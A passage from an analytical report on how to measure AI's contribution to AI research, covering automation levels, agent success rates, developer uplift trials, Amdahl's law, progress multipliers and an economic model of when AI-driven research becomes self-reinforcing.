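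| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress differently from human researchers. For instance, they might never need to write a memo summarizing their results if they could communicate with each other in other ways. In that case, AI could do all the research that matters while some tasks on the list stayed at AL0.

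A task's level in practice also depends on how a laboratory chooses to work. If the laboratory requires a person to approve every result, its tasks can't rise above AL4, however capable its agents are.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how each laboratory divides its compute. The first of these is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

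To calculate it, the company starts from internal work records, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat service, and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude models rate the work in these records on Epoch AI's scale, and the index gives the share at each level. These were the results for August 2026:

| What counts | Share of Anthropic's AI research | More than half? |
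|---|---|---|
| AL3 or above | Over 90% | Yes |
| AL4 or above | 26% | No |
| AL5 | None | No |

The share at AL4 or above had been below 1% in February. Press headlines used the 26% figure, as in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), but a reporter could equally have written that AI takes a large part in over 90% of the work, or that it does none of the work alone.

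AL4 seems the closest match for "contributes more than people", at least if contribution means effort, because AI completes most of the task. At AL3, people still make the decisions and assemble the result, so AI's share of the work may be above or below half. Passing Cotra's removal tests would require something closer to AL5, because if a laboratory removed the people from a task at AL4, nobody would request, correct or approve the work. The lack of any work at AL5 is therefore consistent with her judgment that AI research hadn't reached adequacy, although a policy of requiring human approval could also explain it.

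One could also give AI partial credit at each level. Of all the work, 26% was at AL4 and about 64% was at AL3, which together make up the 90%. Suppose AI gets 80% of the credit for work at AL4, half for work at AL3 and none for the rest. Its total is then 0.26 × 80% + 0.64 × 50%, or 53%. If it gets only 40% of the credit at AL3, its total is 46%. The result therefore depends on how one divides the credit for work that people and agents do together, which is the problem the index was supposed to avoid.

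A straight line through the February and August values would reach one half around February 2027, but this is a weak forecast. Work counts as AI-led only once it reaches AL4, and most of Anthropic's work was at AL3. If much of that work was close to AL4, one better model could push the share far past one half. The share could also level off if the remaining tasks are the ones that need the most direction.

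The records may also be uneven, because an agent leaves a written trace of nearly everything it does, while two researchers who decide over lunch to drop a project may leave none. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two other weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk in having AI evaluate AI's work. These weaknesses matter more for the exact share than for the direction of the trend. Claude's way of rating work would have to change by a very large amount to make a flat trend look like a rise from under 1% to 26%.

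### How the weights can decide the answer

To combine dozens of tasks into one percentage, someone has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose AI leads three of the six phases of research at a laboratory. The table weights the phases first by the hours people would need to do them, and then by how much the laboratory's managers think each one matters to progress.

| Phase | Does AI lead? | Weight by hours | Weight by importance |
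|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | No | 5% | 30% |
| Design | No | 10% | 20% |
| Build | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| Run | Yes | 20% | 10% |
| Analyze | No | 15% | 15% |
| Communicate | Yes | 10% | 5% |
| **AI's share** | | **70%** | **35%** |

AI leads 70% of the work by hours and 35% by importance. If every phase counts equally, it leads exactly half.

The difference between the two columns is invented, but it fits the view of Owen's interviewees that planning takes little of their time and matters a great deal. Unlike hours, importance can't be measured directly, and managers whose job is to choose research directions might overrate the importance of that work.

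Another problem with weighting by the hours people actually work is that those hours shrink when AI takes over. Suppose each percentage point in the table's hours column is one hour of human work. If agents improve until the build phase needs only 4 hours of people's time instead of 40, the total falls to 64 hours, of which 34 are in phases that AI leads. AI's share drops from 70% to 53% because AI got better at building. Weighting by the hours people would have needed without AI avoids this, but then someone has to estimate those hours, often for work nobody would have done by hand.

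If every task counts equally, AI's share depends on how finely the list divides the work. If AI leads six of ten tasks, its share is 60%. Splitting one of the other four into four smaller tasks, none led by AI, lowers its share to 6 of 13, or 46%. Epoch AI's researchers split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and they tried to divide tasks that need research taste more finely because people disagree about those. That is sensible for tracking progress, but it would give such tasks extra weight in a simple count.

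### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete a research task, which is a more concrete measure than levels. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The last condition is important because OpenAI reported at the same time that, when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene in more than half of cases. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that between March and October, agents' rate of success on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

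A month after the announcement, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of tasks that take a person roughly a working day. An intern who needs help can still be useful. If agents attempt 100 tasks, completing 25 alone and another 30 after someone steps in, more than half of their 55 successes involved human intervention. The 25 tasks are closer to AL5, and the 30 are at AL4 or lower, depending on how much the person had to do.

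The rates also vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The low figure for code is compatible with AI writing most of the code at some laboratories, because an agent can write nearly every line of a change and still need an engineer to notice that it solves the wrong problem.

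These results are much weaker than those on benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, while OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't clean because the models come from different companies. This gap is Naam's main point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks select for tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. He also says that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts predicted.

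Naam is probably right that benchmarks exaggerate how much agents can do unaided in a laboratory, but progress there isn't necessarily slow. OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and its rate on the longer ones rose by a factor of 2.7.

OpenAI's September report also found that high-level planning made up a minimal part of its agents' output. This fits the view that people still choose the research directions, but it is weak evidence about what agents can do. Even good planning takes few words, and researchers who like making their own plans may not ask agents for them. A test of whether AI could take over these choices would have to require it to make them.

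### The next-step test

Anthropic ran such a test on a small scale. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher chose a direction that led the work off course for a while. It then showed a Claude model only the session up to that moment and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

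There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time in April 2026. With so few moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments where its researchers had chosen poorly, so the figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. If a person and a model each choose well 70% of the time, the model will usually look better when we compare them only at moments where the person chose badly. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison, and uses it to compare models with one another.

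It also ran a control with 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge, itself a Claude, wasn't simply favouring other Claudes, since it would then have done so in both sets. Hindsight could still have biased its judgments in the first set, because the researcher's choice was known to have gone wrong, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion.

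The two sets together give a rough idea of how the model might do in ordinary research. If w is the fraction of moments where the researcher chooses poorly, then

model's win rate = 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

This reaches one half only when w is about 0.68, so researchers would have to choose poorly about two thirds of the time before always following the model would give better results on average. If they take a wrong turn at 20% of moments, the model's suggestion would be better only 29% of the time. The 29% is only an illustration, because many real moments fall between clearly weak and clearly strong, and the 20% doesn't refer to Mythos Preview alone.

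Researchers would benefit more from asking the model only when they are stuck or unsure. If they can recognize those moments, the model could improve many of their decisions even if its own are worse on average.

Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a small decision. Anthropic describes how its staff move from carrying out tasks that someone else specified, to designing an approach to a given goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. The test mostly covers the second of these. Choosing what a team should build next quarter is a different kind of decision, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

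### METR's tests of judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published some evidence on broader judgment in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The evaluation added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

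In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result is more relevant because designing evaluations is part of AI research. METR's staff do it for a living, so they are well placed to judge whether a design would help them. But a typical human researcher might not meet their standard, and a verdict of "not useful" doesn't distinguish a design that was almost useful from one that made no sense. Scoring philosophical arguments is further from laboratory work, but it tests whether a model can recognize good reasoning when no program can check the answer, as research managers constantly have to do.

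One explanation for the gap is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as with a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. In his own experiment, agents had also done all the engineering but committed too early to weak methods.

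METR's result and the next-step test are compatible because they involve different kinds of work. In a debugging session, the model has a record of everything the researcher has tried so far and only has to suggest the next step. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and then making many choices that fit together, with little feedback.

### Does choosing the direction matter most?

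AI could lead nine tenths of research tasks and still contribute less than people if the work left to people matters most. Anthropic raises this objection to its own evidence, saying that without the judgment to choose problems, Claude would be a capable assistant but couldn't drive AI progress by itself.

The objection has some support from outside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarized one of its conclusions: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell how much those contributions depend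 on choosing research directions.

Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on flashes of insight. It says that field-changing ideas arrive years apart, and gives as examples the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is very good at this kind of work. When Anthropic asked models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. The speedups depend on how slow the starting code is, but the comparison with a person uses the same task.

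Another of Anthropic's experiments came closer to research. It tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was what the weak model achieved alone, and the highest was what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these scores in a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

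People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, as in Anthropic's work on unwanted behaviours, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So the result is good evidence that agents can choose the experiments once somebody has set the goal, but much weaker evidence that they could have set the goal themselves.

Routine progress also involves more direction-setting than Anthropic's reply suggests. Every week, somebody at a laboratory has to decide what to scale up, which failures are worth fixing and when to abandon an approach. These decisions are less dramatic than inventing the transformer, but they still set the direction of research.

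Anthropic's second reply is that AI can speed up research a great deal even if it never learns to choose directions well. The company puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If it takes 5% of a project's time, a researcher who does nothing else could in principle direct 20 projects at once, though all 20 would still depend on people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads METR's assessment as support for this more optimistic view of what AI can do, since METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But he also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

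The third reply is that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test supports this, though only for small decisions and over five months. Results on METR's evaluation-design task don't show it yet.

Much of the disagreement depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run. Suppose it has 1,000 ideas, of which 50 would work, and enough compute to test 100. Choosing at random, it would find about 5 of the good ones. If its researchers can pick good ideas at four times the rate of chance, it would find about 20. If it could test all 1,000, it would find all 50 without having to judge which to try first. Making experiments easier to carry out can therefore replace good judgment, but only if the laboratory also has enough compute to run them.

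Leading laboratories seem to be closer to the first case. Anthropic says that working with highly capable models has led its staff to far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. As long as that is true, knowing which ideas to drop becomes more valuable as agents produce more of them and carry them out faster.

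## How much faster research goes with AI

Shares of code, papers, hours and tasks describe who does the work. To find out whether AI speeds up research, a laboratory has to estimate how long the same results would have taken without it. This before-and-after comparison is the right way to measure speed, although it is a poor way to rank people and AI.

### Uplift and the progress multiplier

Uplift is how many times as much work a person or team gets done with AI as without it. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of 4, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who worked four times as fast without AI.

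The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI itself improves because AI helps with the research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures improvement in effective compute, which is how many times more compute a laboratory would have needed to match a new model using the old algorithms. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold in a year. With a progress multiplier of 2, it grows tenfold every six months, so it grows a hundredfold in a year, not twentyfold.

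The progress multiplier is usually smaller than the uplift because progress depends on compute as well as labour, and agents that double a researcher's output don't double the number of processors she can use for experiments. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, quotes a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

progress multiplier = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If we hold compute fixed to isolate AI's effect, an uplift of 2 makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 4 makes it about 2.1 times as fast. The speed of progress doubles at an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are an informed guess, but for any exponent well below 1, progress speeds up by much less than the uplift.

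### Amdahl's law

Uplift on a researcher's whole job is also smaller than uplift on the parts that AI does best. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer, gives the size of the effect. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose agents make 80% of a project ten times faster. That part shrinks to 8% of the original time, the other 20% stays as it was, and the project takes 28% of the time it used to. It goes about 3.6 times as fast, not ten.

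| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The top right figure relates the contribution threshold to research speed. If AI does half the work instantly, research goes exactly twice as fast. This assumes that "half" means half of the time people would have spent without AI, not half of the lines of code or the tasks. It also assumes that nobody spends time instructing the agents or checking their work, that people's half takes as long as it did before, that they use the time they save for more of the same research, and that nothing else holds the work up, such as a queue for processors. If a project used to take 100 hours and agents do 50 of them instantly, but people spend 15 hours on instructions and checks, the project takes 65 hours and research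 goes about 1.5 times as fast.

The law also assumes the steps come one after another. If agents can do their half while people do theirs, the project takes half as long even when the agents are no faster than people. But one step often can't start until another finishes, because nobody can interpret an experiment before it has run.

Anthropic has already run into one of these limits. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as a case of Amdahl's law. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If Claude cuts the writing to half an hour, the speedup under Amdahl's law is fourfold. But if review now takes three hours because the change is longer or less familiar to the reviewer, the speedup is only 2.9 times.

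Anthropic responded by automating some of the review too. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

### What eight times as much code implies

Amdahl's law in its strictest form can't account for the eightfold rise in merged lines per engineer at Anthropic. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every project still needed the same mixture of code and other work, then even unlimited coding speed would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. So the mixture must have changed, with engineers now producing more code for each hour of other work. It remains unclear how much that extra code is worth.

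Kwa starts with a standard economic model in which research output is C^β × N^(1−β), where C is code, N is everything else and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is one half and only code increases, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

He then varies how easily code can replace other work, which barely changes the estimated uplift. If code is a poor replacement, engineers have little reason to write more of it, so an eightfold rise in code implies that coding has become perhaps 23 times faster. That frees many hours for other work, and uplift is 2.75. If code is a good replacement, engineers spend most of their time on it, so coding only needs to be about 5 times faster to explain the rise, and uplift is 2.9.

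The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. People also write code they barely need, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Correcting for the extra lines per task, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, from coding agents alone, though he says that some of his colleagues disagree. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7.

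### What staff say about themselves

The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask people. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

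Such answers may be unreliable. An earlier Anthropic survey, on Claude Opus 4.6, had a median gain of 100%, or an uplift of 2, according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*. The same post quotes Amodei, who said in February 2026 that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up." By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2 should have sped up progress by nearly 50%, which is still well above Amodei's estimate. Either the respondents overestimated their gains, or AI helped them much more than it helped the rest of the company. The survey had fewer than 20 respondents, so they may not have been representative.

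Part of the problem is that people report how much faster they work when researchers want to know how much more value they produce. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

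Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know how badly people have judged their productivity in the past, reported the smallest gains of any group.

By October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12 on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These were informal polls on Slack, and METR considered them very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If everyone at the company really had an uplift of 12, Greenblatt's formula would put progress at nearly four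 times its normal pace, well above what METR found by other methods.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids relying on self-reports. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. According to Willison, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

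The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools are much better than they were in early 2025. But the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, and that result is still a reason for some suspicion of surveys in which people estimate how much AI speeds them up.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the newcomers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. An 18% cut makes someone about 1.2 times as fast, far below the survey answers.

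METR doesn't trust these estimates, though, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

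A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, three of them take one hour each and the other seven take nine and a half hours each, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 69.5, or by about 30%. If the developer submits only those seven tasks, the trial shows a saving of 5%.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, the estimates implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. These savings are closer to an upper limit on uplift than an estimate of it, because they cover only the tasks people chose to give to Claude,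 including some they would never have done by hand.

In November 2026, METR piloted a trial of how much AI speeds up research. According to METR's summary of *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Few people would refuse to join a trial that gives everyone AI, but this design measures only the gain from a newer model over an older one. The gain from having AI at all would have to be measured separately.

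### Fixed tasks

A laboratory can also leave people out and give each new model the same task. Anthropic does this with a test of speeding up training code, in which the average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times within a year. These numbers measure how much faster the finished code runs, not how much faster anyone does research, so they are neither uplift nor a progress multiplier. Anthropic also warns against reading them as real training speed-ups.

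The nanoGPT speedrun is a similar task, but its starting code left much less room for improvement because people had already cut the training time to under two minutes before METR tested agents on it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise. Experts have also spent years improving the training code at leading laboratories, so gains there may be closer to those in the speedrun than to the factor of 52.

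Even a real 52-fold speedup on one kind of work would do little by itself to speed up research overall. If optimising code takes 5% of a laboratory's working time and AI does it 52 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of about 5%.

### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI makes research much faster, results should arrive more often. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used public records to look for a change of slope in three fields around the start of 2026.

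The clearest change is in software security. The maintainers of cURL, a program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, went from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Here too the later stages grew more slowly. METR cites figures showing that the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by 10%. Attackers can take years to exploit a vulnerability after it is discovered, so the second figure may still catch up.

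In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. In 2026, people using AI solved three problems from well-known lists, which METR calls weak evidence.

The third field, optimisation, is the closest to AI research. METR collected seven long series of records, including the nanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the speed of a commercial program for solving scheduling and planning problems. None showed a clear acceleration. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple AI system improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried it on.

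The seven series are weaker evidence against a speed-up than they look. Only two, nanoGPT and an image-recognition contest, include records that AI helped to set, and a language model is credited in only one change to Stockfish. If hardly anyone has used agents on a problem, its history can't show what agents would do there. METR suggests that differences in spending may explain part of the contrast with software security, where companies have paid for a great deal of AI use. The most relevant discoveries may also be unpublished, because laboratories have good reason to keep more efficient training methods secret. METR's conclusion therefore covers only public discoveries.

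### The trend in model capabilities

The models themselves are harder to hide. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, so its slope roughly measures the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to the index and three other measures, then tested which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures, including the index, showed strong evidence of acceleration.

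The researchers traced this acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Faster progress therefore doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development, because it can come entirely from people finding a better method.

METR tried to separate the causes in its 5 November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, which would make it more relevant to AI research. On Anthropic's version, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

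How the pace appears to have changed depends largely on three models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi points out that, with only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but wouldn't explain why it lasted. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and called this figure uncertain too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

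METR also gave two reasons its estimate could be too high. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. If the normal pace were 25% above METR's baseline, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The second reason is that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other tasks.

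One could instead track how often agents succeed at real research tasks. OpenAI has published such success rates for its own agents, and they rose between March and October 2026. But without figures for earlier years, we can't tell whether progress on real tasks has sped up.

### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic has committed itself to a test of this kind. The system card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, describes the threshold as a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress". The progress multiplier has to reach 2 and stay there. Neither a burst of progress after one breakthrough nor a doubling of code output would count. Once its models reach the threshold, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

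In April 2026, Anthropic said it was well short of the threshold. In its August Risk Report, it still judged that AI had not doubled the speed of research, but with less confidence than before because its models had begun to reach the maximum scores on the tests it relied on, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which reviewed the report, said the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's later estimates of the speedup rose from a factor of at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

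Cotra, who works at METR, believes that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, but METR's published numbers don't quite establish that. If the new pace is twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and the progress multiplier is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. At the ends of METR's range, where the new pace is 1.3 or 3 times the old one, the multiplier is about 1.2 or 2.1. The old pace already included a little help from AI, perhaps 5% by Amodei's estimate for mid-2025, but allowing for that changes the 1.7 only slightly.

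So the answer may depend on whether AI has to account for all of a doubling or only most of it. Anthropic had not yet given its own answer when METR published. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as promising a company report "in the coming weeks" that would include where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

### How a real speed-up could stay hidden

The progress multiplier compares research today with how it would go today without AI. All the evidence from trends compares today with the past instead, which can give a very different result if something besides AI has also changed.

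Changes in compute are the most obvious example of how a chart of progress can mislead about AI's contribution. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 15 points a year on some index, 8 from growing compute and 7 from better methods. AI then makes the methods improve one and a half times as fast, which raises the 7 to 10.5. In the same year, a chip shortage cuts the contribution from compute to 4.5. The models still gain 15 points, so the chart shows a straight line, but without AI they would have gained only 11.5. A large new data centre would cause the opposite error by steepening the line with no help from agents. METR could rule that out at Anthropic only because the company showed it figures for training compute.

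Research problems can also get harder as the easy ones run out. If each new record in the nanoGPT speedrun takes twice as much work as it used to, and AI doubles the work contributors get done, records keep arriving at the old rate. Someone looking only at the dates would conclude that AI had made no difference, even though records would arrive half as often without it. How quickly problems get harder affects the returns to research and whether one speed-up leads to another.

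AI's help may also go unrecorded. The speedrun made little progress between January and August 2025 but progressed regularly from September, and METR finds it conceivable that contributors were using AI without saying so. Testing this would require a group of equally good contributors who had worked without AI over the same months, and METR's second trial suggests that few people would volunteer to do that.

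## Whether passing one half starts a self-reinforcing loop

AI research becomes self-reinforcing when each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, even though the next one is harder to find. We can't tell from Bostrom's crossover when this happens, because in its simplest version problems never get harder. In a model economists use, problems do get harder, and the share of research AI must do before progress accelerates by itself depends on how quickly they do. That share is one half only in a special case.

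*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the current use of AI in AI research. Some observers see the beginning of the loop that Good described, while others see a more mundane change, like the replacement of machine code by modern programming languages. Either view involves some feedback, as with Crowcroft's compilers, so the two sides mostly disagree about how strong it is.

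### When problems get harder

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = k × L^λ / A^β

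where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, a team of fixed size progresses half as fast after each doubling of A.

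The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. At r = 1.5, doubling cumulative research effort produces 1.5 doublings of software efficiency, raising it to about 2.8 times its previous level.

When people do all the research, a laboratory has to keep hiring to maintain its pace if β is above zero. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute. Better software lets the same processors run more AI researchers, or better ones, so we can assume that research labour doubles whenever A doubles. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β, so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. When λ is 1, this factor is 2^(1/r − 1), which is about 0.79 at r = 1.5 and 1.35 at r = 0.7.

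If the first doubling takes a year, the next four take this many months:

| Returns to research | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| r = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| r = 0.7 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 39 |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under five years if nothing intervened. At r = 0.7, the fifth doubling alone takes more than three years. Successive doublings get faster when r is above 1 and slower when it is below 1, whatever the value of λ, but λ affects how quickly the pace changes. At r = 1.5 with λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so the acceleration is much gentler.

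Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The exponents can change as software improves, so a self-sustaining acceleration can begin and then stop. In this model, even full automation produces an explosion only if r is above 1 and stays there, whereas Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce one.

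### The share AI needs

At the contribution threshold, people still do half of the work. To include them in the model, suppose that human labour stays constant while AI's labour grows in proportion to A, and let s be AI's share of the total. A 1% rise in A then raises AI's labour by 1% and total labour by s%. The growth rate goes up by λs% because of the added labour and down by β% because the problems are harder. Progress speeds up only if λs is greater than β, or

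s > 1/r

| Returns to research | AI's share must exceed |
|---|---|
| r = 3 | 33% |
| r = 2 | 50% |
| r = 1.5 | 67% |
| r = 1.2 | 83% |
| r = 1 or less | No share is enough |

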